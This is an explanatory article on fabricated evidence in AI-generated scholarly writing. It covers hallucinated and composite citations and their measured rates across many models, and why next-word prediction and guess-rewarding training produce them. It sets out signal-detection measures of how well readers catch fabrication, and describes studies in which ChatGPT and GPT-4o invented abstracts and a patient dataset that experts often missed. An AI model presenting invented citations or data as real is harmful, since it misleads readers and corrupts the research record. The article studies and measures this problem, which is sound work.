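# How readers mistake fabricated evidence in AI-generated writing for genuine research

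## What is fabricated evidence, and how often do language models produce it?

Fabricated evidence is a citation, statistic, dataset or finding that a text presents as real but that doesn't match any actual source or measurement. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce it, most visibly when a user asks them for references. Researchers usually call this hallucination. Many scholars now use these models to draft papers and reference lists, and some of the fabricated evidence ends up in published work.

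In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one such reference. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but the three researchers and the journal do. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider. Some words of the title appear in the titles of the researchers' genuine papers, and the volume and page numbers are plausible for 2022. The digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that a publisher gives an article, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

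### Kinds of fabricated evidence

An invented reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. The Schleider example is also a composite reference, meaning an invented reference assembled from real parts. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls these references "chimeric" and defines them as ones in which each element is plausible by itself and some come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. One of İlter's cases cites ContrastiveMix, a real paper by Do, Lee and Hwang on searching across languages, but credits it to Lin, Chen and Liu and changes its subject to understanding spoken language. Another attaches invented authors and a longer title to Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, but keeps the correct preprint number, so anyone who looks up the number finds a real paper with nearly the right name.

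Other invented references have no real counterpart. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 invented references from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by their most obvious defect. Sixty-six were entirely made up, 27 mixed real and false details, and four carried a valid identifier that belonged to another paper. Two still had unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".

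Evidence can also be fabricated when the reference is real. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a scheme for checking student dissertations, reserves its third level for cases where the cited work exists and every detail of the citation is correct, but the work does not support the claim. Examples include invented quotations and made-up percentages attributed to real works. Other fabricated evidence includes statistics with no source, tables and datasets of measurements that nobody took, and whole studies, with participants and methods, that nobody ran.

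Nearly all the published rates concern references, because these are easier to check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that bibliographic details are among the few model outputs that can be checked against an authoritative record. Percentages and survey results have no comparable record, so the figures below don't directly measure how often models invent data.

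The definition also leaves out intent. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, separates falsehoods that a model produces without any aim to deceive from those that a person deliberately uses it to produce. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dentistry paper that cited a garbled version of his own preprint and listed it as a *Nature* article. One of that paper's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that a chatbot had suggested the citation and that it was included by accident. A paper mill, a business that sells authorship of papers, could print the same citation on purpose, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the page. Intent matters for deciding what should happen to the author, though people disagree even there. The ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini would treat invented references as misconduct where the references are themselves the data, as in a literature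 review.

### Why a text predictor invents references

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. To generate text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, selects one, appends it and repeats. If a user asks for a paper on single-session therapy, the model is likely to start with a surname common in that literature, then add likely co-authors, a title that fits the topic, and a journal and volume that fit the other details. Each choice is plausible given the earlier ones, but no step checks whether a paper with those details exists.

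Language models easily learn the form of a reference because it is the same across millions of examples. The match between particular authors, titles and page numbers is close to arbitrary, so a model can learn it only by seeing that particular information, preferably many times. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different title and year. All three titles were plausible for a computer scientist, but none of the titles or years was correct.

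Kalai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on such errors. They start from an easier task, which is to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the sorter: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Let *err* be the share of errors in what the model writes, and *err*ₛ the share of statements it sorts wrongly. Then

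*err* ≥ 2 · *err*ₛ − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually little after initial training. For references, |V|/|E| is tiny, since every real title has a huge number of wrong combinations of authors, journal and pages. If a model sorts true references from false ones no better than a coin, *err*ₛ is near one half, and nearly everything it writes of that kind will be false. For arbitrary facts the bound takes a simple form: the error rate should be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays.

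Invention is avoidable despite the theorem, since a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem applies to a model fresh from its initial training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because later training and testing reward guessing.

Measurements fit the account fairly well. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references and compared them with the real records. Among the 81 that matched a real paper at least in part, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and the model reproduced the records of papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. The study tested only one model on a small sample, but Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) saw the same tendency in psychiatry in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity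 on Citation Fabrication*. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, a heavily studied disorder, and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, a much less studied one.

Composite references arise because a model can get one part of a reference right and another wrong. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, checked 108,000 references that nine models produced from memory. Author names were wrong most often. When asked for 15 references, no model got the author names right in more than 14% of them, while the best model got 40% of titles right. The team also trained simple classifiers on one model's internal activity, each to predict errors in a single field. The classifiers worked well on their own field but performed close to chance on the others, which suggests that the model has no general signal that a reference is false.

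### What looking things up changes

Most of the tests so far concern models working from memory. Many chatbots can now search the web, which reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference entry. The models got 83.6% of fields right. They invented only 1.8% of fields, and missing details were much more common. Only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct, and field accuracy dropped from 92.7% for famous papers to 65.0% for recent ones, which suggests that the models still relied partly on memory. When the models revised their entries against records from bibliographic databases, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

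In that test, the model describes a real paper, so the results cannot show how often a searching model invents a source. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) address this more directly in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They checked the web addresses that ten systems cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of addresses were dead and had no trace in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These addresses had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and may have missed a few real pages. The highest rate came from a "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Another such agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so a system's design evidently matters. A link-checking tool cut dead addresses to under 1% in three newer models.

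A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. In Linardon and colleagues' sample, 33 of the invented references came with a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles. Checking links and bibliographic details also can't reveal when a real paper is cited for a finding it does not contain.

### How often models invent references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest current test. The team removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it in full, without web search. They then searched four indexes for every title and counted a response as fabricated if no index held a matching paper.

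Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. Rates by model ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Old and small models raise the average, so the results for the five models released in 2026 are more useful. Of their responses, 35.3% were fabricated and 31.8% were correct in every field. Even the most accurate model in the test got every field right only 54.6% of the time. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists typically had a correct first author and invented co-authors.

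Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabricated. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had itself been invented, so the model had no original to recover. This may make the task harder than ordinary citing.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran a larger audit in March 2026 on smaller models: ten systems, four academic fields and 69,557 references. The rates ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These depend heavily on the matching rule. Each reference received a score out of 100 for its resemblance to a real record, and anything under 80 counted as hallucinated. With the cut-off at 65, the range shrinks to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Naser classes 58.3% of the "hallucinated" items as probably real papers with faulty details, and only 6.0% as resembling nothing at all. (Ansari's much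 larger share of complete inventions comes from a set in which human checkers had already confirmed each item as a probable hallucination.)

When models in the same audit had to list papers from memory, the fabrication rates were 55.0% for "seminal" work and 74.1% for "recent" work. These are well above most of the per-model figures, probably because those figures also include prompts where the model only had to choose from a supplied list of papers. Naser also reports that no model cited anything unprompted, and concludes that asking for citations causes models to invent them. But the prompts in that condition told the models not to cite, so the result is weak evidence for that conclusion.

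Two other tests help show how much the results depend on a test's design. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for batches of computer science references.

| Test | Task | What counts as fabricated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Supply one missing biomedical reference | Title in none of four indexes | 10.2%–98.4% by model |
| Naser | List papers on a topic, or choose from a supplied list | Match score under 80 | 11.4%–56.8% by model |
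| Xu and colleagues | List 10, 20 or 30 papers in a field | No close match for the title | 14.23%–94.93% by model |
| Linardon and colleagues | Write a literature review | No source found by hand search | 19.9% for GPT-4o |

The choice of models accounts for much of the spread in rates. Within every family that Topaz and colleagues tested at several sizes, the smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references. Rates also vary with the subject and date of the references. Naser's rate was 26.6% in language processing and AI and 50.1% in structural engineering, whose literature is less openly available. In Xu and colleagues' test, 27.61% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The same model can also have quite different rates in different tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a rate of 14.23% in Xu and colleagues' test and 28.9% in Naser's.

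Errors in checking citations can far outnumber actual fabrications. İlter first reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced, then repeated the audit using the authors' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The software used in the first audit had garbled identifiers while reading PDF files.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, collected 636 references from short papers on 42 topics. Of the references, 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, and Naser uses these rates as a baseline. The 18% and the 35.3% for 2026 models come from different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't show that models have got worse. A model writing a general essay can cite any famous work, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit one particular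 sentence.

### Spotting AI writing is a different task

Authorship detection means judging whether AI wrote a text, while fabrication detection means judging whether the evidence in the text is real. People often confuse the two, but a model can report real results accurately, and a person can make results up.

In biomedicine, AI-assisted writing is far more common than fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 show signs of AI-assisted writing. An earlier audit by the same group, which Retraction Watch covered in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), found a reference to a non-existent paper in about one in 277 papers from the first weeks of 2026. The samples differ, and the audit would have missed invented data. But if both rates applied to the same set of papers,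 a reader who could identify AI-assisted writing perfectly would flag roughly 250 papers for every one that contained an invented reference.

Such a reader would also miss fabrications made without AI. Xu and colleagues found a security paper from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, that cites a 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications". They checked the complete proceedings of that conference, and the paper is not in them.

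## How is a reader's ability to detect fabrication measured?

Measuring a reader's ability to detect fabrication requires counting both the fabricated papers they catch and the genuine papers they wrongly call fabricated. The first count alone is a poor measure of skill, because a reader who calls every paper fabricated will catch every fabrication. Signal detection theory combines the two counts. Psychologists first used it to study how well people notice signals such as faint tones, and have since applied it to lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

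### The measures

When a reader judges a mixture of fabricated and genuine items, the hit rate, *H*, is the share of fabricated items the reader calls fabricated. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of genuine items the reader calls fabricated.

The theory assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion. Fabricated items arouse more on average, but there is overlap, because some real abstracts look odd and some invented ones look fine. The reader sets a threshold and calls anything above it fabricated. A lower threshold raises both *H* and *F*. To raise *H* and lower *F* together, the reader has to get better at telling the items apart. The theory gives each of these a separate measure:

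*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average suspicion that fabricated items arouse and the average for genuine items. When *d′* is 0, the reader cannot tell them apart. Response bias, *c*, is how far the reader's threshold is from the neutral point. A positive *c* means that the reader leans towards "genuine" when unsure, and a negative *c* means the opposite. Misinformation studies, such as *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, often count accepting a true item as a hit, which reverses the sign of *c* but leaves *d′* unchanged.

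*d′* is independent of bias only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of item. Researchers can test this with ratings but not with yes-or-no answers. If readers rate their suspicion from 1 to 6, a researcher can treat each step of the scale as a possible threshold, calculate *H* and *F* for each, and plot *H* against *F*. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random fabricated item gets a higher suspicion rating than a random genuine one. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* uses the AUC because this measure draws on the whole rating scale and needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. For yes-or-no data, researchers can estimate the AUC as Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z.

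In a small study, a reader may raise no false alarms, which makes z(*F*) minus infinity. Researchers commonly correct for this by adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. Zero false alarms in ten genuine items then becomes a rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

Many studies report only the percentage of correct answers, which mixes sensitivity with bias. This percentage also depends on the proportion of fabricated items. If one item in 100 is fabricated, a reader who calls everything genuine is right 99% of the time without detecting any fabrication. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar confusion in medicine. Radiologists in the 1940s sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, and researchers later found that this was partly because the radiologists were using different thresholds.

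### A worked example from 2022

Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts with detectors*, took 50 abstracts from recent issues of five leading medical journals. They gave the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT each paper's title and the name of the journal, and asked for an abstract in that journal's style. This version could not browse the web, and its training data ended more than a year before the papers appeared, so it had to invent the results. The invented patient numbers were plausible in scale, with a correlation of 0.76 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale.

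Four members of the research team judged 25 abstracts each. For each title, a coin flip decided which of two reviewers got the real abstract and which got the invented one. The reviewers knew the set contained both kinds and labeled each abstract "original" or "generated".

| | Reviewer answered "generated" | Reviewer answered "original" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 invented abstracts | 34 | 16 |
| 50 real abstracts | 7 | 43 |

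The hit rate is 34/50, or 68%, and the false-alarm rate is 7/50, or 14%. Since z(0.68) is 0.47 and z(0.14) is −1.08, *d′* is about 1.55 and *c* is about 0.31. The estimated AUC is 0.86, compared with 0.94 for a software detector on the same abstracts.

Gao and colleagues' reviewers got 77 of 100 judgements right, where a guesser would expect 50, although Sebo (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?*, writes that they did only slightly better than chance. For comparison, readers in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* had a median *d′* between 0.25 and 0.40. The positive *c* means that Gao's reviewers accepted invented abstracts more often than they rejected real ones, although Gao and colleagues took the seven false alarms as a sign that the reviewers were highly sceptical.

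The estimate is imprecise. Even if all 100 judgements were independent, a 95% interval for *d′* would run from about 1.0 to 2.1. The invented abstracts also came from an early model, and the team used the model's first attempt every time. The study illustrates the method well but is weak evidence of how well readers would detect fabrications by the models of 2026.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose one of these reviewers flags an abstract. The chance that it really is fabricated depends on the base rate, *p*, which is the share of all abstracts that are fabricated:

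P(fabricated, given a flag) = *pH* / [*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

In Gao and colleagues' test, half the abstracts were fabricated, and 83% of the reviewers' flags were correct. If only 100 of 10,000 abstracts were fabricated, reviewers with the same hit rate (68%) and false-alarm rate (14%) would flag 68 fabricated abstracts and 1,386 genuine ones, so only about 5% of their flags would be correct.

| Base rate | Flagged abstracts that are fabricated | Unflagged abstracts that are fabricated |
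|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 4% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.04% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100, reviewers with the same hit rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% (a *d′* of 2.9) for half of their flags to be right. A flag from an ordinary reader is therefore a good reason to check a paper, but much too weak to support an accusation.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by *H*/*F*, here 4.9, whatever the base rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply this to the opposite judgement, that a piece of research looks convincing. The judgement multiplies the odds that the research is sound by

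P(convincing, if sound) / P(convincing, if unsound)

They argue that the denominator of this fraction matters most. Sound work usually looks convincing, so how much a good impression tells a reader depends on how often unsound work looks convincing too. Gao and colleagues' reviewers judged 86% of real abstracts and 32% of invented ones to be real, a ratio of 2.7, so their approval was modest evidence that an abstract was real. If they had approved invented abstracts as often as real ones, the ratio would be 1 and their approval would be no evidence.

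### Design choices that change the answer

The base rate also affects how people judge. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons. When targets were rare, people's threshold shifted much closer to "nothing there" (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller.

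A similar effect occurs when people judge headlines, a task closer to reading a paper than searching an image for a weapon or a tumour is. In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, people who saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines made more errors, and faster ones, on the rarer type. This suggests that a study in which half the items are fake will overstate how many fakes people catch when fakes are rare. If Gao and colleagues' reviewers kept their *d′* of 1.55 but raised their threshold to a *c* of 1, their hit rate would fall to 41% and their false-alarm rate to 4%. If 1 in 100 items were fabricated, about 10% of their flags would then be right. The real shift might be smaller, because journal readers rarely find out whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people were told after every trial.

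Warning readers also affects how well they do. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, Gao said that the reviewers were "very suspicious" because they knew about the fakes, and that someone who simply came across one of the abstracts might not spot it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI content. In one, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI were 85% accurate, compared with 52% for people who didn't. That study had only 21 participants, and accuracy alone can't show whether the warning made them better at recognising AI or just more suspicious. Even a neutral question about accuracy may act as a mild warning, because it draws attention to something readers often ignore.

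Time limits and access to search can change what a test measures. A reader with an hour and a bibliographic database can look up a reference, but a reader with two minutes and no database can only judge whether it looks right. Gao and colleagues mention neither a time limit nor a rule about searching. The real abstracts in their study were already published, so readers could have identified one by searching for a sentence from it. A test that allows this mostly measures whether readers bother to search.

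Readers' accuracy can change during a long session. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked 1,054 people to judge news fragments. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, as participants increasingly answered "fake". Stanislaw and Todorov describe a comparable problem in factories, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold for rejecting an item rises. Loth and colleagues' participants drifted the other way, towards rejecting more fragments.

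A reader who sees only an abstract also lacks the methods, tables and references, any of which might expose a fabrication or make it more believable. Some researchers instead show two items side by side and ask which is fake. The reader's threshold for calling an item fake then doesn't affect the result, and the share of correct choices equals the AUC. But scores are higher than for single items. With a *d′* of 1.55, an unbiased reader would get 86% of pairs right and 78% of single items. Outside experiments, readers seldom have a genuine item to compare with the fake one.

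"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject or someone who knows what AI writing looks like. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which people recognised AI-written personal profiles 50–52% of the time, close to guessing. People who used language models for writing every day, however, recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. That skill may do little to help readers spot an invented trial described in plain prose. Knowing which trials exist would help more. Loth and colleagues report that people who called themselves familiar with fake news were better at judging whether a machine had written a fragment (a correlation of 0.35). However, machines had written about 98% of the fragments, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would have scored well.

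Finally, results depend on whether researchers ask readers to judge if a text is AI-generated or if it is true. Gao and colleagues asked reviewers whether abstracts were generated. Every generated abstract in their set had invented results and every original had real ones, so reviewers could answer correctly by noticing either the writing style or the invented results. They described the abstracts they suspected as vague and formulaic, and only eight of the 50 invented abstracts used the journal's own headings. The reviewers may have recognised ChatGPT's style without noticing anything wrong with the results. In Sebo's study, ChatGPT wrote the abstracts from the full text of real papers, so a reader who identified them correctly would have detected AI authorship but no fabrication.

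Readers seem to be better at judging whether a text is true than whether AI wrote it. Ramos lists 24 estimates of how well people recognise AI text, and only two are clearly above 50%. The intervals around these estimates treat the number of readers as the sample size, so studies with only a handful of readers were unlikely to produce a result clearly above 50%. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles in which people rated the accuracy of news, and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. The materials differ too much for a direct comparison. Most of the false news came from fact-checking websites and may have been unusually easy to recognise. In three papers that took headlines directly from news outlets as they appeared, people were worse at telling true news from false and leaned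 towards believing what they read.

A better design varies authorship and truth independently, using true and false items from both people and machines, and has readers judge both. Loth and colleagues used this design, but with too few human-written fragments to rule out that readers have a modest ability to recognise machine writing.

### Missing comparisons and ratings of trust

Some studies give readers only fabricated items. Their results include a hit rate but no false-alarm rate, so *d′*, *c* and AUC cannot be calculated. For example, a hit rate of 68% gives a *d′* of 1.55 if readers also flag 14% of genuine items, but a *d′* of zero if they flag 68% of them.

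Pfänder and Altay give an example of how testing people only on false news can mislead. In study A, people accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news. In study B, they accept 80% of true news and 50% of false news. The gap is 30 points and *d′* is 0.84 in both studies. If the studies included only false news, people in study A would seem far better at detecting it, because they reject 80% of it, compared with 50% in study B.

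The same problem affects tests of training. Pfänder and Altay cite evidence that media literacy tips and educational games can reduce belief in false news partly by making people doubt true news too. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested one such game using both true and false headlines, measured the results with the AUC, and found no evidence that players had become better at telling them apart.

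A study also can't measure how well readers detect AI writing if every text it shows them was written with AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 251 people choose which of two opinion pieces a human had written. All the writers had used a chatbot, and half had been warned that a detection tool would scan their work. The judges picked the warned writer 54% of the time. This is evidence of some difference between the two groups' writing, but it doesn't show how well the judges could tell AI-assisted writing from writing done without AI.

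Ratings of trust or credibility don't show whether readers suspect fabrication, because a reader can distrust a study they believe is real if it is small, badly written or unwelcome. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*, eight experts gave AI-written abstracts an average of 4.7 out of 10 for quality and the originals 8.1, although the AI had worked from the full text of real papers. Loth and colleagues also found a group of "Skeptics" who gave low ratings to everything, and a low average rating for fabricated items may come from readers like these. Researchers can use trust ratings to measure discrimination if readers rate genuine items too, but the result will still mix belief that the evidence exists with opinions about its quality, so a study has to ask readers whether they think the evidence is fabricated.

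### What a detection study should report

- The number of fabricated and genuine items, how the researchers chose them, and how they checked that the genuine ones were genuine.
- The model, its date and the prompt, and whether the researchers used its first output or picked the best of several.
- The exact question, and what readers knew about the presence and share of fakes.
- The time allowed, access to search, any feedback, and how much of the surrounding document readers saw.
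- The number of readers, their knowledge of the subject and their experience with AI writing.
- Hits and false alarms as separate counts, with *d′* or AUC, *c*, and margins of error that allow for repeated judgements by the same reader.
- The share of flags that would be right at a base rate like the one readers face outside the study.

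## Can experts tell an invented study from a real one?

Unlike ordinary readers, specialists know many of the studies in their field, the usual size of an effect and how a colleague would describe a routine finding. This knowledge seemed to help in 2023, when reviewers at a scientific conference clearly separated invented abstracts from genuine ones. But in late 2024, a group of experienced reviewers read a full manuscript about invented patients, and most didn't notice that AI had written it. The two experiments differed in much more than the AI model used. In both, the researchers asked reviewers whether AI had written the text, not whether the results were real, so the experiments give only indirect evidence of how well experts detect fabrication.

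### Twenty invented abstracts at a real conference

The conference experiment has the better design, because its reviewers judged invented and genuine abstracts together. Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues ran it during the review for a 2023 conference in Vienna on judgement and decision-making (*Evaluating science*, 2024). They asked ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) for a title and abstract in each of 20 subfields, such as forecasting and prosocial behaviour. They requested hypotheses, methods and analyses in at most 700 words but gave it no study to describe, so the model made everything up.

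Researchers who submitted work to the conference could also review for it, and 217 of them agreed to judge four abstracts instead of the usual three, knowing that one would come from AI. Each reviewer received only abstracts in their areas of expertise and had two weeks to rate them.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the invented abstracts averaged 6.69 for likelihood of being AI-generated and 4.01 for research quality, while the genuine abstracts averaged 2.73 and 6.88. These figures may include some ratings by GPT-4, which also acted as a reviewer, but the estimated gaps for human reviewers alone are similar, at 4.15 points for AI likelihood and 2.79 for quality. The gap in AI likelihood is about 1.5 standard deviations, close to the *d′* of 1.55 that Gao and colleagues' four reviewers achieved with medical abstracts. Individual reviewers still disagreed a good deal, with a correlation of only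 0.33 between two reviewers' AI-likelihood ratings of the same abstract.

This is good evidence that experts aren't helpless, but several features of the experiment made the task easier than ordinary reviewing. The reviewers knew that one of their four abstracts was AI-generated, so they could compare the four and pick the oddest. They worked unsupervised, so some could have pasted the abstracts into a detection program. Shcherbiak and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers were probably more familiar with language models than other researchers at the conference. GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models, and the prompt gave it no specific content. Someone trying to pass off an invented study would probably supply a plausible design and revise the result.

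The quality ratings are harder to interpret. The invented studies may have looked worse, with vague designs and predictable results, but reviewers may also mark a text down just because they suspect AI wrote it, as Shcherbiak and colleagues point out. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) describes an essay contest at the journal *Stroke* where this seems to have happened. Reviewers identified authorship correctly exactly half the time and rated the AI essays higher for composition, yet they were strongly biased against any essay they suspected was written by AI. To separate the two explanations at the Vienna conference, researchers would need ratings from reviewers who had heard nothing about AI.

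Shcherbiak and colleagues also asked their reviewers how likely the findings were to replicate. This question comes closer than any other in these experiments to asking whether the findings were real, but the published analysis concentrates on authorship and quality.

GPT-4 did much worse than the human reviewers. Its ratings of invented and genuine abstracts differed by only 0.28 points for likelihood of being AI-written and 0.12 for quality, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o did no better when the test was repeated. GPTZero, a commercial AI-writing detector, told the two kinds of abstract apart better than the human reviewers did.

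AI reviewing has improved a lot since then. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of articles beat unusually good expert reviews on every measure they could construct. But a model can write a useful review and still overlook invented data. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI research agents, includes a manuscript with a fabricated dataset in which all the results end in the same decimal digits. Only Claude Opus 4.7, running in the programming tool Claude Code, noticed the pattern. The other agents criticised smaller problems with reproducibility instead. This was a single task, so it is weak evidence about AI reviewers in general.

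### One manuscript with nearly 1,000 invented patients

In *Artificial intelligence as author*, Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues (2025) tested a better model and a whole paper by having GPT-4o write a study of which patients survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Sharma (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as Author*, a summary for clinicians, that the model created a dataset of nearly 1,000 patients, analysed it and drafted about 1,500 words with 20 references. The team then had it revise the draft several times to meet CONSORT, a reporting standard for clinical trials.

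Fourteen reviewers judged the manuscript, first as if they were journal editors and then as peer reviewers. All had at least five papers with five or more citations each (an h-index of at least 5), a fairly low bar for experience. They knew in advance that AI might have written the manuscript.

As editors, six of the 14 rejected the manuscript, six sent it to peer review and two accepted it outright. As peer reviewers, six recommended rejection, four asked for major revisions and four recommended acceptance after minor revisions. When Öztürk and colleagues asked whether they had recognised the manuscript as AI-generated, 11 said they had not.

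This shows that a study invented by GPT-4o can get past experienced reviewers, even after a warning. Based on the counts, at least five of the 14 neither noticed that AI had written it nor recommended rejecting it.

The reviewers saw no human-written manuscripts, so the experiment gives only their hit rate for detecting AI authorship, 3 in 14 (21%), and their *d′* is unknown.

The hit rate is also uncertain. With 14 reviewers, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 51%, and this accounts only for differences between reviewers. The team tested only one manuscript, so they could not estimate how much the hit rate depends on the topic or on how they prompted the model.

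Only three reviewers recognised the manuscript as AI-generated, so at least three of the six recommendations to reject were not detections. Reviewers often reject genuine papers because the sample is small, the analysis is poor or the findings are not new. Rejection is evidence of fabrication only if reviewers reject invented papers more often than genuine ones.

Rejecting a fabricated study also has different consequences from detecting the fabrication. If a reviewer suspects that the patients are invented, the editor can be alerted and can ask for the hospital's records. A reviewer who only finds the discussion superficial will explain how to improve it, and the author can then send a better version to another journal.

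The 78.6% is the share of reviewers who missed the AI authorship, and the share who missed the fabrication could be higher or lower. The three reviewers who recognised AI authorship may have assumed that a real team had used a chatbot to write up a study of real patients. AI-written papers can report real experiments, as the three workshop manuscripts in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* did. Some of the 11 who missed the AI authorship may still have doubted the data.

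### Does knowing the subject help?

If expertise helps readers spot invented studies, specialists should do best on the topics they know best. Abani, Volk and colleagues (2023) tested this with 13 board-certified veterinary neurologists in *ChatGPT and scientific papers in veterinary neurology*. The researchers chose three recent papers on topics they expected the neurologists to know to different degrees. For each paper, they gave ChatGPT the subject and keywords and had it write an alternative abstract, introduction and reference list. ChatGPT could not have copied the papers' results because they were published after its training data ended.

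The neurologists first read the two abstracts and decided which one AI had written, with the option of saying they could not tell. They then read the introductions and references and decided again. Abani and colleagues asked them not to search the internet or consult other sources.

| Subject | Expected familiarity | Correct from abstracts alone | Correct after introductions and references |
|---|---|---|---|
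| Dogs that detect coronavirus by smell | Low | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Cannabinoid receptors | Moderate | 4 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Steroid-responsive meningitis-arteritis, an inflammatory disease of dogs | High | 7 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

From the abstracts alone, the neurologists were right in 15 of 39 judgements (38%). Guessing between two abstracts would give about half right, or somewhat fewer if people sometimes say they can't tell, so the neurologists showed no sign of being able to tell the real abstract from the invented one. Even on the most familiar subject, they got only seven of 13 right.

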